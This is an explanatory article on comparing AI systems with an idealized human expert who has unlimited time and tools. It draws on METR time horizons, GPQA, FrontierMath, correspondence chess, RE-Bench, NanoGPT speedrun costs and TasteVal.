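# Comparing AI with a human expert who has unlimited time and tools

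## What the comparison with an unlimited-time expert means

Researchers who evaluate AI systems usually compare them with people. An AI system's score on a set of medical questions is easier to interpret if the reader knows how doctors do on the same set. The human baseline for a task is the result people achieve on it, or the time they take. In principle, researchers can get a baseline simply by paying people to attempt the task and recording what happens.

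Some work that AI systems now do is too large to compare with a human's results on the same task. Suppose a system reads a million lines of code in a day and returns a list of errors. No person has read all of that code, so the owner has to judge whether the system did the job well enough to rely on its list, without a human reviewer's list to compare it with.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a job of this size, in which a set of AI agents (models that take actions by themselves, step after step) searched for security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the agents narrowed the kernel's more than 40 million lines to about 7%, or roughly 2.8 million, and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours, more than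 security researchers could check by hand. People can test each reported bug by trying to trigger it, but counting the bugs the agents missed would take a second, better review of the same 2.8 million lines.

One solution is to imagine the missing reviewer as a skilled expert with as much time and as many tools as the job needs. The idealized-human baseline is what that expert would achieve, and it is meaningful even if nobody ever has that much time.

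### Measured, estimated and idealized baselines

A measured baseline comes from observing people do the task. Evaluators call the people they pay to do the task "baseliners". An estimated baseline is a figure for human time or performance that someone judged or calculated without anyone completing the task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses both kinds. According to its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals to attempt most of its tasks. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from the trial runs that check whether a task works.

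"Measured" and "estimated" describe how someone got a figure, while "idealized" describes whose performance it represents. A measured baseline can therefore come close to an idealized one. If the baseliner has all day and a full set of tools for a two-hour task, more time would probably change little. For the million-line review, there is nobody to observe, so the idealized baseline has to be an estimate.

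Published checklists for AI evaluations only partly cover this situation. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading the quality of AI benchmarks, gives a benchmark full marks for human performance if its makers report it and explain how they obtained it. The scheme also has a "not applicable" option for tasks that no human can complete. The million-line review fits neither case very well, because a person could read all of the code given enough time, but nobody is going to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, covers the situation better. Under this standard, developers who have no human baseline should explain why and give readers another way to interpret the score, such as the scores of earlier models or a summary of expert judgments. If they rely on expert judgment alone, they should describe how they collected it.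 An idealized-human baseline is an expert judgment of this sort, so developers who use one should also describe how they arrived at it.

### A standard of quality and a measure of length

People use the imagined expert in two ways. One is as a standard of quality, to judge whether a skilled person would have found a particular error. The other is to measure a task's length, also called its human time, which is the number of hours the expert would take to do it.

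An expert used as a standard for quality gets plenty of time, so that a miss can't be blamed on haste, but one used to measure a task's length should work quickly, because the measure is how much time the expert needs. METR asks its baseliners to finish as quickly as they can. Length also counts only human hours, not the AI's running time. An eight-hour task is one that would take a person eight hours, even if an AI agent finishes it in one.

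A bug in OpenBSD, a free operating system, shows that a task can have an answer on one count but not the other. For 27 years, OpenBSD's networking code contained a flaw in the part that handles selective acknowledgement, by which a receiving computer reports which pieces of a transmission have arrived. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found it. The programmer who added the code to OpenBSD in November 1998 later wrote about the bug in APNIC Blog's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) and accepted responsibility for committing it. The case is fairly clear on quality. The flaw is real, and a skilled programmer can recognise it. An expert with ample time ought to catch it when reviewing that code, so a review that misses it falls short of the standard.

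The number of hours an expert would need to find the bug is unknown. The 27 years it went unfound are calendar time, during most of which presumably nobody was looking, and no one logged the hours that people did spend reading that code. The figure would also depend on the assignment. An expert handed the one faulty file might need an afternoon, while an equally skilled expert told to find whatever is wrong with OpenBSD might spend years before reaching the same bug.

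### Choices that settle the answer

The OpenBSD case has no length partly because nobody has specified the imagined expert's situation. For the comparison to have a definite answer, someone has to decide which expert is meant, how much time and which tools they get, whether they already know the project, whether they must finish or only try, and whether they work alone or in a team.

The comparison depends on the choice of expert. METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. In a note on its method's limits, METR (2026) adds that top engineers, such as those employed at AI laboratories, would be faster. The choice can matter more for quality, because missing a bug that only a handful of specialists would recognise counts against a review only if the expert is one of them. Patent law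 has long used an idealized person too. Examiners judge whether an invention was obvious by imagining a practitioner of average skill who, under the EPO's *Chapter VII* on inventive step, has had access to all the prior work in the field.

Unlimited time is a very harsh standard. An expert with endless time could check every line of a program against every other line, and would eventually find any error a person can recognise. Every real review fails by that standard, including those done by people. The owner of the million lines probably wants the milder standard of what a careful professional would find in the time such a job deserves. Someone then has to specify how many weeks or months that is.

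The expert's tools also affect the comparison, though they are easier to overlook than time. METR generally keeps the comparison even by giving its human baseliners the same instructions and resources as the AI agents. An idealized expert might have better tools. In the workflow that APNIC Blog describes, a model reads code and guesses where a bug is, and the system then tests the guess by running the code. An expert who may only read the code is at a disadvantage against that system. But an expert who can use the latest AI models is hardly a human baseline any more, and the standard will rise each time a developer releases a better model.

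How long a task takes depends heavily on prior knowledge of the project. METR designs its tasks to need none, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. These low-context workers are skilled but new to the project, so they spend part of the time learning how things fit together, which someone who has worked on the same code for years does not need to do. METR therefore thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take to do equivalent work in an ordinary job. Unlimited time makes up for most of the effect on quality, since a newcomer can study the code until it is familiar. But the newcomer may still be unable to tell whether a strange piece of behaviour is an error or a deliberate decision, if the answer depends on a conversation that nobody wrote down.

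METR leaves failed attempts out when it estimates how long a task takes people. Suppose that three baseliners attempt a task. One finishes in 2 hours, another finishes in 8, and the third gives up after 10. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (multiply the n times together and take the nth root), which here is 4 hours. Counting the third person's time as more than 10 hours would raise the geometric mean to at least 5.4. METR excludes failures because its baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but it concedes that including them would make its task lengths longer. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, objects that the analysis then treats each task's length as exactly known, even when few people attempted the task or none succeeded.

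Whether the expert must finish the task or only try also determines how good the AI system's result has to be. If the expert must finish, the AI system has to produce a correct result, but if the expert only has to try, the AI system only has to match whatever an honest attempt produces. On a hard enough task, that attempt may produce nothing, and an AI system that also fails would then match the expert.

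### One person or many

Whether a team would help depends on whether the work is divisible or serial. Divisible work splits into independent pieces that many people can do in parallel. Serial work cannot be split this way because later steps depend on what was learned in earlier ones, as in debugging a complex system where each repair uncovers a new problem.

METR counts only the first as long. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it applies the same rule to a search for needles in a haystack of ten million words. By that rule, reviewing a program by checking each function separately is a short task repeated many times, even if it would take one reader many months. A review that has to catch errors arising between distant parts of the program is more serial, because the reader must remember one part while studying another.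 Two people could therefore agree on the total hours for a million-line review and still disagree about whether it is a long task.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, suggests in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that longer tasks are easier to divide among people. Fixing one failing test might take an hour, and splitting that work among several people would be impractical because each step depends on exactly how the previous one left the code. A month-long software project has parts that different people can build at the same time, and teams nearly always do projects of several person-years (a person-year is one person's working time for a year, about 2,000 hours). Cotra cites a colleague's proposal that the calendar time a large team would need may be a better measure of a task's difficulty than the hours one person would need working alone.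 The two figures are nearly equal for tasks of a few hours. They could differ greatly for a task of several person-years, so there would be at least two defensible answers to how long an expert would take.

Cotra also points out a limit to this. Dividing a project so cleanly that nobody on the team needs to understand the whole takes time, perhaps two months for a six-month project, and the team's total has to include that planning.

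### Ngo's t-AGI

The idea of grading AI systems by how much time a human expert gets predates most of these measurements. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposed it to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly one that can do the full range of human intellectual work. It defines a t-AGI as a system that does better than most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t for the task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at things like recognising objects in a picture, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams or writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at writing a large piece of software such as a new operating system. A one-year AGI would have to beat them at practically everything. Ngo grants that some projects take people much longer than a year, but argues that these can almost always be broken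 into parts that can be done without a view of the whole.

The definition specifies experts because most people have little experience of most tasks. Most humans hardly play chess or program, so beating "most humans" at either is not a well-defined achievement. Ngo doubts that the exact level of expertise makes much difference.

To cover performance beyond any single person, Ngo extends the scheme to a (t,n)-AGI, which beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. For reviewing, a system would meet the standard for t = 1 month and n = 50 if it outperformed every possible team of 50 reviewers given a month. Ngo thinks of superintelligence as a (t,n)-AGI with t = 1 year and n = 8 billion. The extended standard is stricter even when n = 1, because the system must then outperform the best person alive, while a t-AGI only has to beat most experts.

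Ngo's scheme sets t in advance, whereas in the comparison with an unlimited-time expert, the task determines how much time is enough. The scheme specifies how skilled the experts are, how many there are and how long they have, but leaves tools and prior knowledge open. It also doesn't specify how much computing power the AI system may use or how many copies of it may run at once. Ngo sets that question aside, arguing that a system able to do a task at all will nearly always be able to do it with little computing power.

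*BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human task times from AI models' performance, credits Ngo with the general idea of expressing AI capability in human time and METR with turning it into a measurement, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

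## Science questions, mathematics and chess: do time and tools close the gap?

The comparison with an unlimited-time expert assumes that a skilled person who keeps working, with good tools, will eventually finish the task. That is plausible for reading code, where the reader can always open another file. It is less obvious when the person does not understand the question, or when the task is a game that computers play far better than people. Some evidence on how much time and tools help comes from evaluations that gave people difficult science questions and mathematics problems with internet access, and from correspondence chess, where players have long had days to think about each move.

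### GPQA: web access without the training

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, and tried to make them hard for an intelligent outsider with a search engine. To check whether they had succeeded, Rein and colleagues gave the questions to highly skilled people who were not experts in the subject and let them use the web without restriction.

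*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA as test material, reports that the non-experts spent over 30 minutes on average and got 34% right. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% when corrected for problems the experts identified afterwards.

Guessing alone would score 25%, so the non-experts' 34% overstates how many questions they could work out. If a person works out a fraction k of the questions and picks one of the four options at random on the rest, their average score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 34% then corresponds to k = 12%, and a score of 65% to k = 53%. This model is crude because people can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer, but accounting for that would make the non-experts' figure even lower.

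So half an hour with a search engine did very little to replace years of training. With unlimited time, the same outsider could close the gap by spending five years on a chemistry doctorate before returning to the question, but they would then be an expert. An idealized-human baseline therefore has to separate time spent on the task from time spent learning to do it. The simplest way is to assume that the person is already fully trained and count only the hours after that.

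The result also matters to anyone who checks an AI system's work. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), a critical review of AI safety benchmarks, GPQA's makers wanted to help experts "reliably get truthful information from AI systems that surpass human capabilities". The non-experts stand in for those future experts, who will be checking answers they could not have produced. If the analogy holds, giving those experts more time to check will not be enough by itself.

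AI systems have since passed the experts, though the usual comparison exaggerates the margin. Evaluators mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. Artificial Analysis' results page, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and PhD experts at 65%. But the 65% appears to be the experts' score on the larger set of questions. Rein and colleagues kept a question in Diamond only if both expert validators had answered it correctly and most non-experts had not, so those experts must have scored higher than 65% on the subset.

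### The FrontierMath competition

GPQA's non-experts had tools but lacked training. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI tested people with strong mathematical ability but little time. Epoch runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems ranging from advanced undergraduate to research level. To get a human baseline, it brought roughly forty people to MIT, some of them exceptional undergraduates and others specialists in a branch of mathematics. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code in any language, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400.

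Each team solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Eight problems, about 35%, were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium setting, then the best AI system on the benchmark, solved five problems (22%), and at least one human team also solved each of those five.

Epoch put human performance on the competition problems at about 20–30%, between the average and the pooled figure. The average is probably too low a baseline, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory). The pooled figure is too high, because it counts eight human attempts at each problem against one by the AI system.

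It then estimated what the same people would score on the whole benchmark, where 40% of the problems are research-level, compared with 70% in the competition. To do this, it calculated a separate score for each level of difficulty and weighted the scores by each level's share of the full benchmark.

| | Score on the 23 competition problems | Reweighted to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
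| Solved by at least one team | about 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 22% | about 37% |

Epoch based its best guess for the human baseline, 30–50%, on this reweighting. It doubted the method because o4-mini had scored 19% on the full benchmark, about half of what the reweighting predicts. If the reweighting inflated the human scores in the same proportion, the human range would be roughly 15–27%.

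The 30–50% figure applies to the same 4.5 hours, not to a longer period. Epoch thinks it very possible that people would improve substantially with more time, and points to machine-learning tasks on which human scores keep rising with added hours, but it did not estimate how large the improvement would be.

The time limit probably mattered. A team of four or five people working for 4.5 hours has 18 to 22.5 person-hours, which is less than an hour for each of the 23 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the benchmark's results page, says that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and that the hardest take days. At three hours each, the 23 problems would need 69 hours of specialist time, at least three times what any team had. The AI system faced no such pressure because it needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

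The pooled score is the closest result in the data to one for people with more time, but it is a poor substitute. Eight teams working for 4.5 hours each put in the same total time as one team working for 36 hours. The eight teams could not build on one another's partial results, while a single team could build on its earlier work, but they had eight times as many people and a wider range of specialities.

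It is also unclear whether time was the main obstacle. According to a note by Epoch, the average team solved roughly half of the eight problems that need no more than an undergraduate's background, and the teams together solved six (75%). Together they solved only two of the other fifteen, even though the advanced problems were worth double points. This looks similar to GPQA, where people failed because they lacked the background. But problems that need more background also tend to be harder, and a specialist with a week might have solved many of them, so we can't tell from the competition whether background, difficulty or time was the main obstacle.

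The scores are also approximate because some of the 23 competition problems may have had wrong official answers. A team that solved one of those problems correctly would have got no credit. In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

### FrontierMath in September 2026

AI systems now score far higher than these humans did. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of problems harder than any in the original benchmark, and the best score at launch was about 5%. 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the corrected version by September 2026. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while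 Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own.

The way the Tier 4 problems were written provides a kind of idealized-human baseline. Most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each did a few weeks of research in their own field and condensed the result into a single question with an answer that a computer can check. So for every sound problem, at least one person with the right background has reached the answer, given weeks to work on it. If "the expert" means whoever knows each problem's area best, with unlimited time, the expert's score should be close to 100%, and Astra roughly matches it. If it means a single mathematician attempting all the problems, the score would presumably be far lower, since nobody works at the frontier of all these fields.

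Even the higher figure slightly overstates human ability, because the authors chose questions to fit results they already had. That is easier than answering someone else's question.

This kind of baseline is not available for problems with no known answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom test AI systems on 68 conjectures and questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open as of August 2026. The AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra resolved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four systems tested resolved none. No person was known to have resolved either problem, and whether a specialist would have done so with another year of work is unknown. Lean can check Astra's proofs without an answer to that question.

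### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players work under conditions close to those of the imagined expert. They send each other their moves, formerly by post and now mostly through a server. The ICCF, the game's international federation, has a standard time limit of 50 days for every 10 moves. Players may use chess engines (programs that analyse positions and recommend moves), databases of millions of past games, and tablebases, which give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces on the board.

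In top-level correspondence chess, almost nobody wins any more. The final of the 33rd world championship ran from November 2022 to August 2025, with 17 players and 136 games. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and 10 wins, all 10 of them because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. The ten players who got those wins drew all their other games and shared the title. The next final began in December 2024 with 15 players. Tani (2026), in the following year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records that they had finished 54% of their games by August 2026 and had drawn every one.

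In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, describes how the person's contribution shrank. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards had only two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

In between, there was a period when a person with an engine could beat another person with an engine. In one of Edwards's games, the engines of the time rated castling highest because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but the other side could draw that endgame by setting up a blockade. Edwards saw this and moved a rook instead, which led to a different endgame that could be won, though the win was too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move, which Edwards called "human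 inspired and computer confirmed".

Such chances became rare after engines based on neural networks arrived. Edwards thinks a human player's main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked, with a plan too long for the engine to evaluate. Edwards tried this in the world championship final and spent 37 moves forcing a single pawn forward. The rules of chess let a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The next step would have taken longer than that, and the game was drawn.

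The results show that any remaining human contribution is too small to win games between players who all have strong engines. The person may still add something that the results can't reveal, because good play by both sides in chess seems to lead to a draw, and a draw looks the same whether the player improved on the engine's moves or copied them. These events also don't include engines playing alone, which would be the obvious comparison.

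Edwards also gives some evidence on what time achieves without strong tools. Edwards recently used modern engines to check old correspondence games, played before engines were strong enough to matter, and nearly all of them contained serious errors. The players were among the best correspondence players in the world, and they had days for each move and shelves of books. It seems that past a certain point, more thinking did not help them find their mistakes.

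### If the expert may build any tool

Whether an expert with unlimited time could beat a chess or Go program may depend on whether their tools include a computer. AlphaZero taught itself to play both games far better than any person. It is doubtful that someone with only a Go board could ever beat it, even with unlimited time for each move. But someone who also had a computer could win easily by writing a better Go program and playing the moves it recommends. People wrote AlphaZero, so a person with enough time could presumably write something as good or better, though using it may seem like cheating.

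The argument applies well beyond Go. People also built the language models that now answer science questions and search code for bugs, so an expert with unlimited time, computing power and data could build one and hand the task over to it. By definition, no AI system could then exceed the idealized-human baseline, so comparing a system with that baseline would not show how good the system is.

Taking away the computer doesn't fully solve the problem if time is literally unlimited, because a program is a list of instructions that a patient person can carry out with pencil and paper. Suppose an engine examines ten million positions a second and a person can work through one a minute. The person would need about 19 years without sleep to do one second of the engine's work. That is absurd as a description of a chess player, but it is possible if time is unlimited.

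Unlimited time can also favour the machine. Chess is a finite game, so even a slow computer that tried every possibility would play perfectly if it could run for long enough. By that standard, machines were superhuman at chess as soon as someone described the search procedure, long before any program could beat a strong player in a real game.

Forbidding the expert to write any programs would go too far. Mathematicians write short programs to check cases, and AI systems do the same. In FrontierMath, both the human teams and the AI systems could run code. An expert without code would be working under worse conditions than an ordinary professional. There is also no natural line between a ten-line script that tests an idea and a program that does the whole job.

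The better reply is that "unlimited tools" was never a sensible condition, and that anyone making the comparison has to specify the tools by date or level. Chess shows why the date matters. The rule allowing engines stayed the same, but "a strong player with the best available engine" meant something quite different in 2017, when Edwards could still out-research opponents, than it did a few years later.

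FrontierMath's rules for AI systems are very specific. They list the mathematical software libraries by version number and limit any piece of code to 30 seconds on "typical commodity hardware for the year 2025". The rules for the human teams were looser. They set a level of technology instead of a date, allowing ordinary programming and web search but not generative AI.

*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at planning research experiments. Its 24 experts could use a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, and the AI systems under test worked through the same agent with the same computing budget and the same amount of time. But the experts could not use AI to design their experiments or interpret the results, because that was the skill being compared. It seems a good general rule that the expert may hand over any part of the work except the part being compared, and that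 both sides should use the same named version of the tool for the rest. This rule is harder to apply to a task such as code review, where finding the error is nearly the whole job and most useful tools help to find it.

Limiting the expert to a fixed set of tools isn't enough, because people can use old tools to make new ones. A computer and a compiler (a program that turns written code into something the machine can run) are enough to start writing AlphaZero. An expert with unlimited time could begin with the tools of 2025 and end up with those of 2035. The comparison therefore also needs a time limit, or a rule about what the expert may build. In practice, a time limit mostly solves the problem. Someone with three months for a review has time to write some scripts to help with it, but not to set up an AI laboratory.

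The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* already requires developers who include a human baseline to report at least how much time the participants had and what resources they could use, such as the internet or biological design tools. According to the standard, poorly supported participants can produce a baseline that is too low, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Comparing a model with an imagined expert who has too many tools causes the opposite error, because a model well beyond any working professional would still seem to fall short of the human standard.

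## Research engineering: what more hours buy an expert

FrontierMath's human teams all stopped after 4.5 hours, and Epoch did not estimate how much better they would have done with more time. The evidence is better for research engineering, the work of building and running the experiments that improve AI models. Its problems are often open-ended, because an engineer can nearly always make a training program a little faster or a model a little more accurate. Researchers can therefore score a person's solution after each hour and plot the human baseline as a curve.

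### RE-Bench

METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks, in 2024. Neev Parikh, one of its researchers, described the tasks on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Can AIs do AI R&D?* In each task, the participant starts with a weak solution and tries to improve it. In two tasks, the goal is speed, for example making a small piece of code run faster on a graphics processor (GPU). In three, the goal is to lower a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In one of these three, the model must be built without division or exponentiation, so the standard designs don't work. In the last two tasks, the goal is to get better answers out of a model, for example on programming problems.

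*RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. According to Parikh, METR found these experts through professional contacts, in leading PhD programmes, and among applicants for its own engineering jobs who had passed earlier tests. It tried to give each person a task in their speciality and let them use the internet and AI chatbots.

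METR scored all the results on one scale, where 0 means no improvement on the starting solution and 1 means matching the reference solution, which the task's author wrote over a few days to a week. Between those points, the scale is roughly linear. If a script takes 8 minutes at the start and the reference version takes 4, a version that takes 6 minutes scores 0.5. Participants can also beat the reference, so a version that takes 3 minutes scores 1.25. Progress is easier at the lower end of the scale because METR left some easy improvements for participants to find early.

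With a total of two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 total hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Parikh explains that the experts achieved little in the first two hours because they were reading the code and researching the problem. Agents often wrote a first solution within minutes, but later they tended to get stuck repeating the same approach.

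Those agents ran on 2024 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their scores are now only of historical interest. METR has since added RE-Bench to the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which tabulates pass-or-fail results from METR's time-horizon runs, lists a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6. The human scores are still useful here, mainly because of how METR got a figure for 32 hours.

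### A 32-hour score from eight-hour attempts

None of the baseliners worked for 32 hours, so to get a human score for that time on a task, METR picked four people at random from those who had attempted it and kept the best of their scores. It repeated this many times and averaged the results. For 16 hours it did the same with two people, and for 64 hours with eight.

Suppose that six people attempted a task and scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. Averaging over every possible choice of people gives these scores:

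| Total hours | People picked | Average of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 4 | 1.02 |

The score rises with the hours even though no one worked longer than eight hours. It cannot exceed 1.1, the highest score anyone achieved in that time.

The owner of an AI agent can realistically split its time into half-hour runs, starting afresh each time and keeping the best result. Parikh said that 16 half-hour runs did much better than one eight-hour run for all the models METR tested. The owner has to pay for every run, including the discarded ones, because nobody can know in advance which will be best.

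For people, the method substitutes for an experiment METR didn't run. Like the pooled score of the FrontierMath teams, it could err in either direction. Four people each have to learn the code separately. If that takes two hours, the best of the four has six hours left to improve the solution, while one person working for 32 hours would have 30. This makes the 32-hour figure too low.

On the other hand, the method takes the best of four attempts, which gives four chances to start with the right idea. A single person of average ability might spend all 32 hours on an approach that was never going to work, so the figure may overstate what a typical baseliner would have done in that time. It probably still understates what the best baseliners would have done.

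The reference solutions suggest that longer work by one person helps. Parikh recalled that the best agents averaged about 0.6 with the largest time budgets, slightly below what people averaged in eight hours. The task authors spent far longer than eight hours on their reference solutions, which score 1 by definition. But they also designed the tasks, so they knew more about them than any baseliner did.

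### Comparing at equal cost

RE-Bench compares people and AI agents at equal time. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that METR chose time because it was simpler than money. But an hour of an expert's work cost much more than an hour of an agent's. METR (2026) has since proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is the better choice below that budget and the human above it.

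Let H(x) be the improvement from spending x dollars on human work, and A(x) the improvement from spending x dollars on the agent. The expenditure horizon is the x above zero at which A(x) = H(x). If people improve a program by 1% for every $2,500, then H(x) = x/2,500 percent. An agent that quickly finds improvements worth 1.3% and then finds nothing more has an expenditure horizon of 1.3 × $2,500 = $3,250.

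The two curves cross only if the agent's returns fall off faster than the human's. METR suggests this might happen because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run adds little once the first has found most of them. A person is slower at first but can move on to other kinds of ideas.

### What a one-percent speed-up costs

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Contributors start from the current record and submit changes that make training faster. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

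Nobody had logged the hours behind these records, so the human curve is an estimated baseline. METR interviewed two prolific contributors about how long they had spent on six of their records.

| Record | Speed-up | Hours reported | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
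| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For record 34, the contributor spent about 20 of the 25 hours exploring, mostly without success, and only three to five hours tuning the idea that worked. For record 58, the contributor tried about 30 ideas over roughly three days at Christmas, and one worked. Record 43 was an exception, a one-line change that worked almost immediately. Someone who already knew the right ideas would need only a small fraction of the total hours.

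Because six records are a small sample, METR also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind each record from the code changes and the discussion around them. The model's estimates came to about 10 hours for each 1%. But on the six records from the interviews, its total was 37% below what the contributors had reported. METR therefore multiplied the estimate by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

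The correction factor has a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the cost of a 1% speed-up between about $1,600 and $3,900. That range excludes about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. This is about 28 hours for each of that contributor's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two reported. The estimate also excludes the work of people who tried but never set a record, and of researchers whose papers contributors borrowed from. METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human effort.

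### The AI side of the comparison

METR then had agents based on six AI models start from record 78, which trains in about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on computing and model fees. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their programs again. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

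Some of this improvement was of little use outside the test. The maintainer of the speedrun judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up, and 60% of Opus 4.8's, came from changes worth accepting. Other changes were too closely fitted to the exact finishing line. METR thinks its setup wasted money, since experiments accounted for 70–90% of most agents' costs. But it argues that a cheaper setup would probably not have raised the horizons much, because the agents had largely run out of good ideas.

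The assumed cost of human work matters much more. METR recalculated the two best models' horizons with a lower and a higher figure:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

A tenfold increase in the human cost makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long, even though the agent's results stay the same. If METR has underestimated the human effort, the true horizons are longer than it reported. The reported horizons are also already out of date. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

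### TasteVal: the same engineer for everyone

One of the speedrun contributors told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn designed *TasteVal*, the test mentioned earlier, to measure experiment planning separately from programming speed. Someone with excellent ideas can still score badly in RE-Bench by programming slowly, whereas in TasteVal the shared coding agent does all the programming and participants only describe experiments and decide what to try next.

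The eight tasks include choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist harmful prompts. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one GPU and 120 hours overall. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. The best expert attempt on each task is the human baseline.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure efficiency by how much computing a participant needs to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, the model needs about 17 GPU-hours to reach the score the best expert finishes with after 40. But when Opus 5.5 used its whole budget, its final improvement was only 1.14 times as large as the expert's.

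Everyone used the same coding agent, so a difference between an expert and a model can't come from how fast they write code. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means the human baseline is an expert with an AI engineer, who can probably try more experiments than an expert working alone. The figure of 2.3 might be different with another coding agent, or for experts who did their own programming.

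The arrangement may also have held the experts back, because they couldn't read the agent's code or quickly test something themselves. They seem to have missed being able to do so, since they asked a median of 28 questions per attempt about what the agent was doing. The models asked questions in only 69% of their attempts, with a median of four in those attempts.

The experts also had to learn how to give instructions. An automatic check rejected proposals that were too vague or that specified too much of the code. It rejected an average of 5.6 proposals in each of the best expert attempts, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten GPU-hours and the last ten. Rejected proposals didn't use any of the computing budget, so their direct effect was small. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether this arrangement held back a model and found that Opus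 4.8 did about as well when it wrote its own code. They did not run the same test with people.

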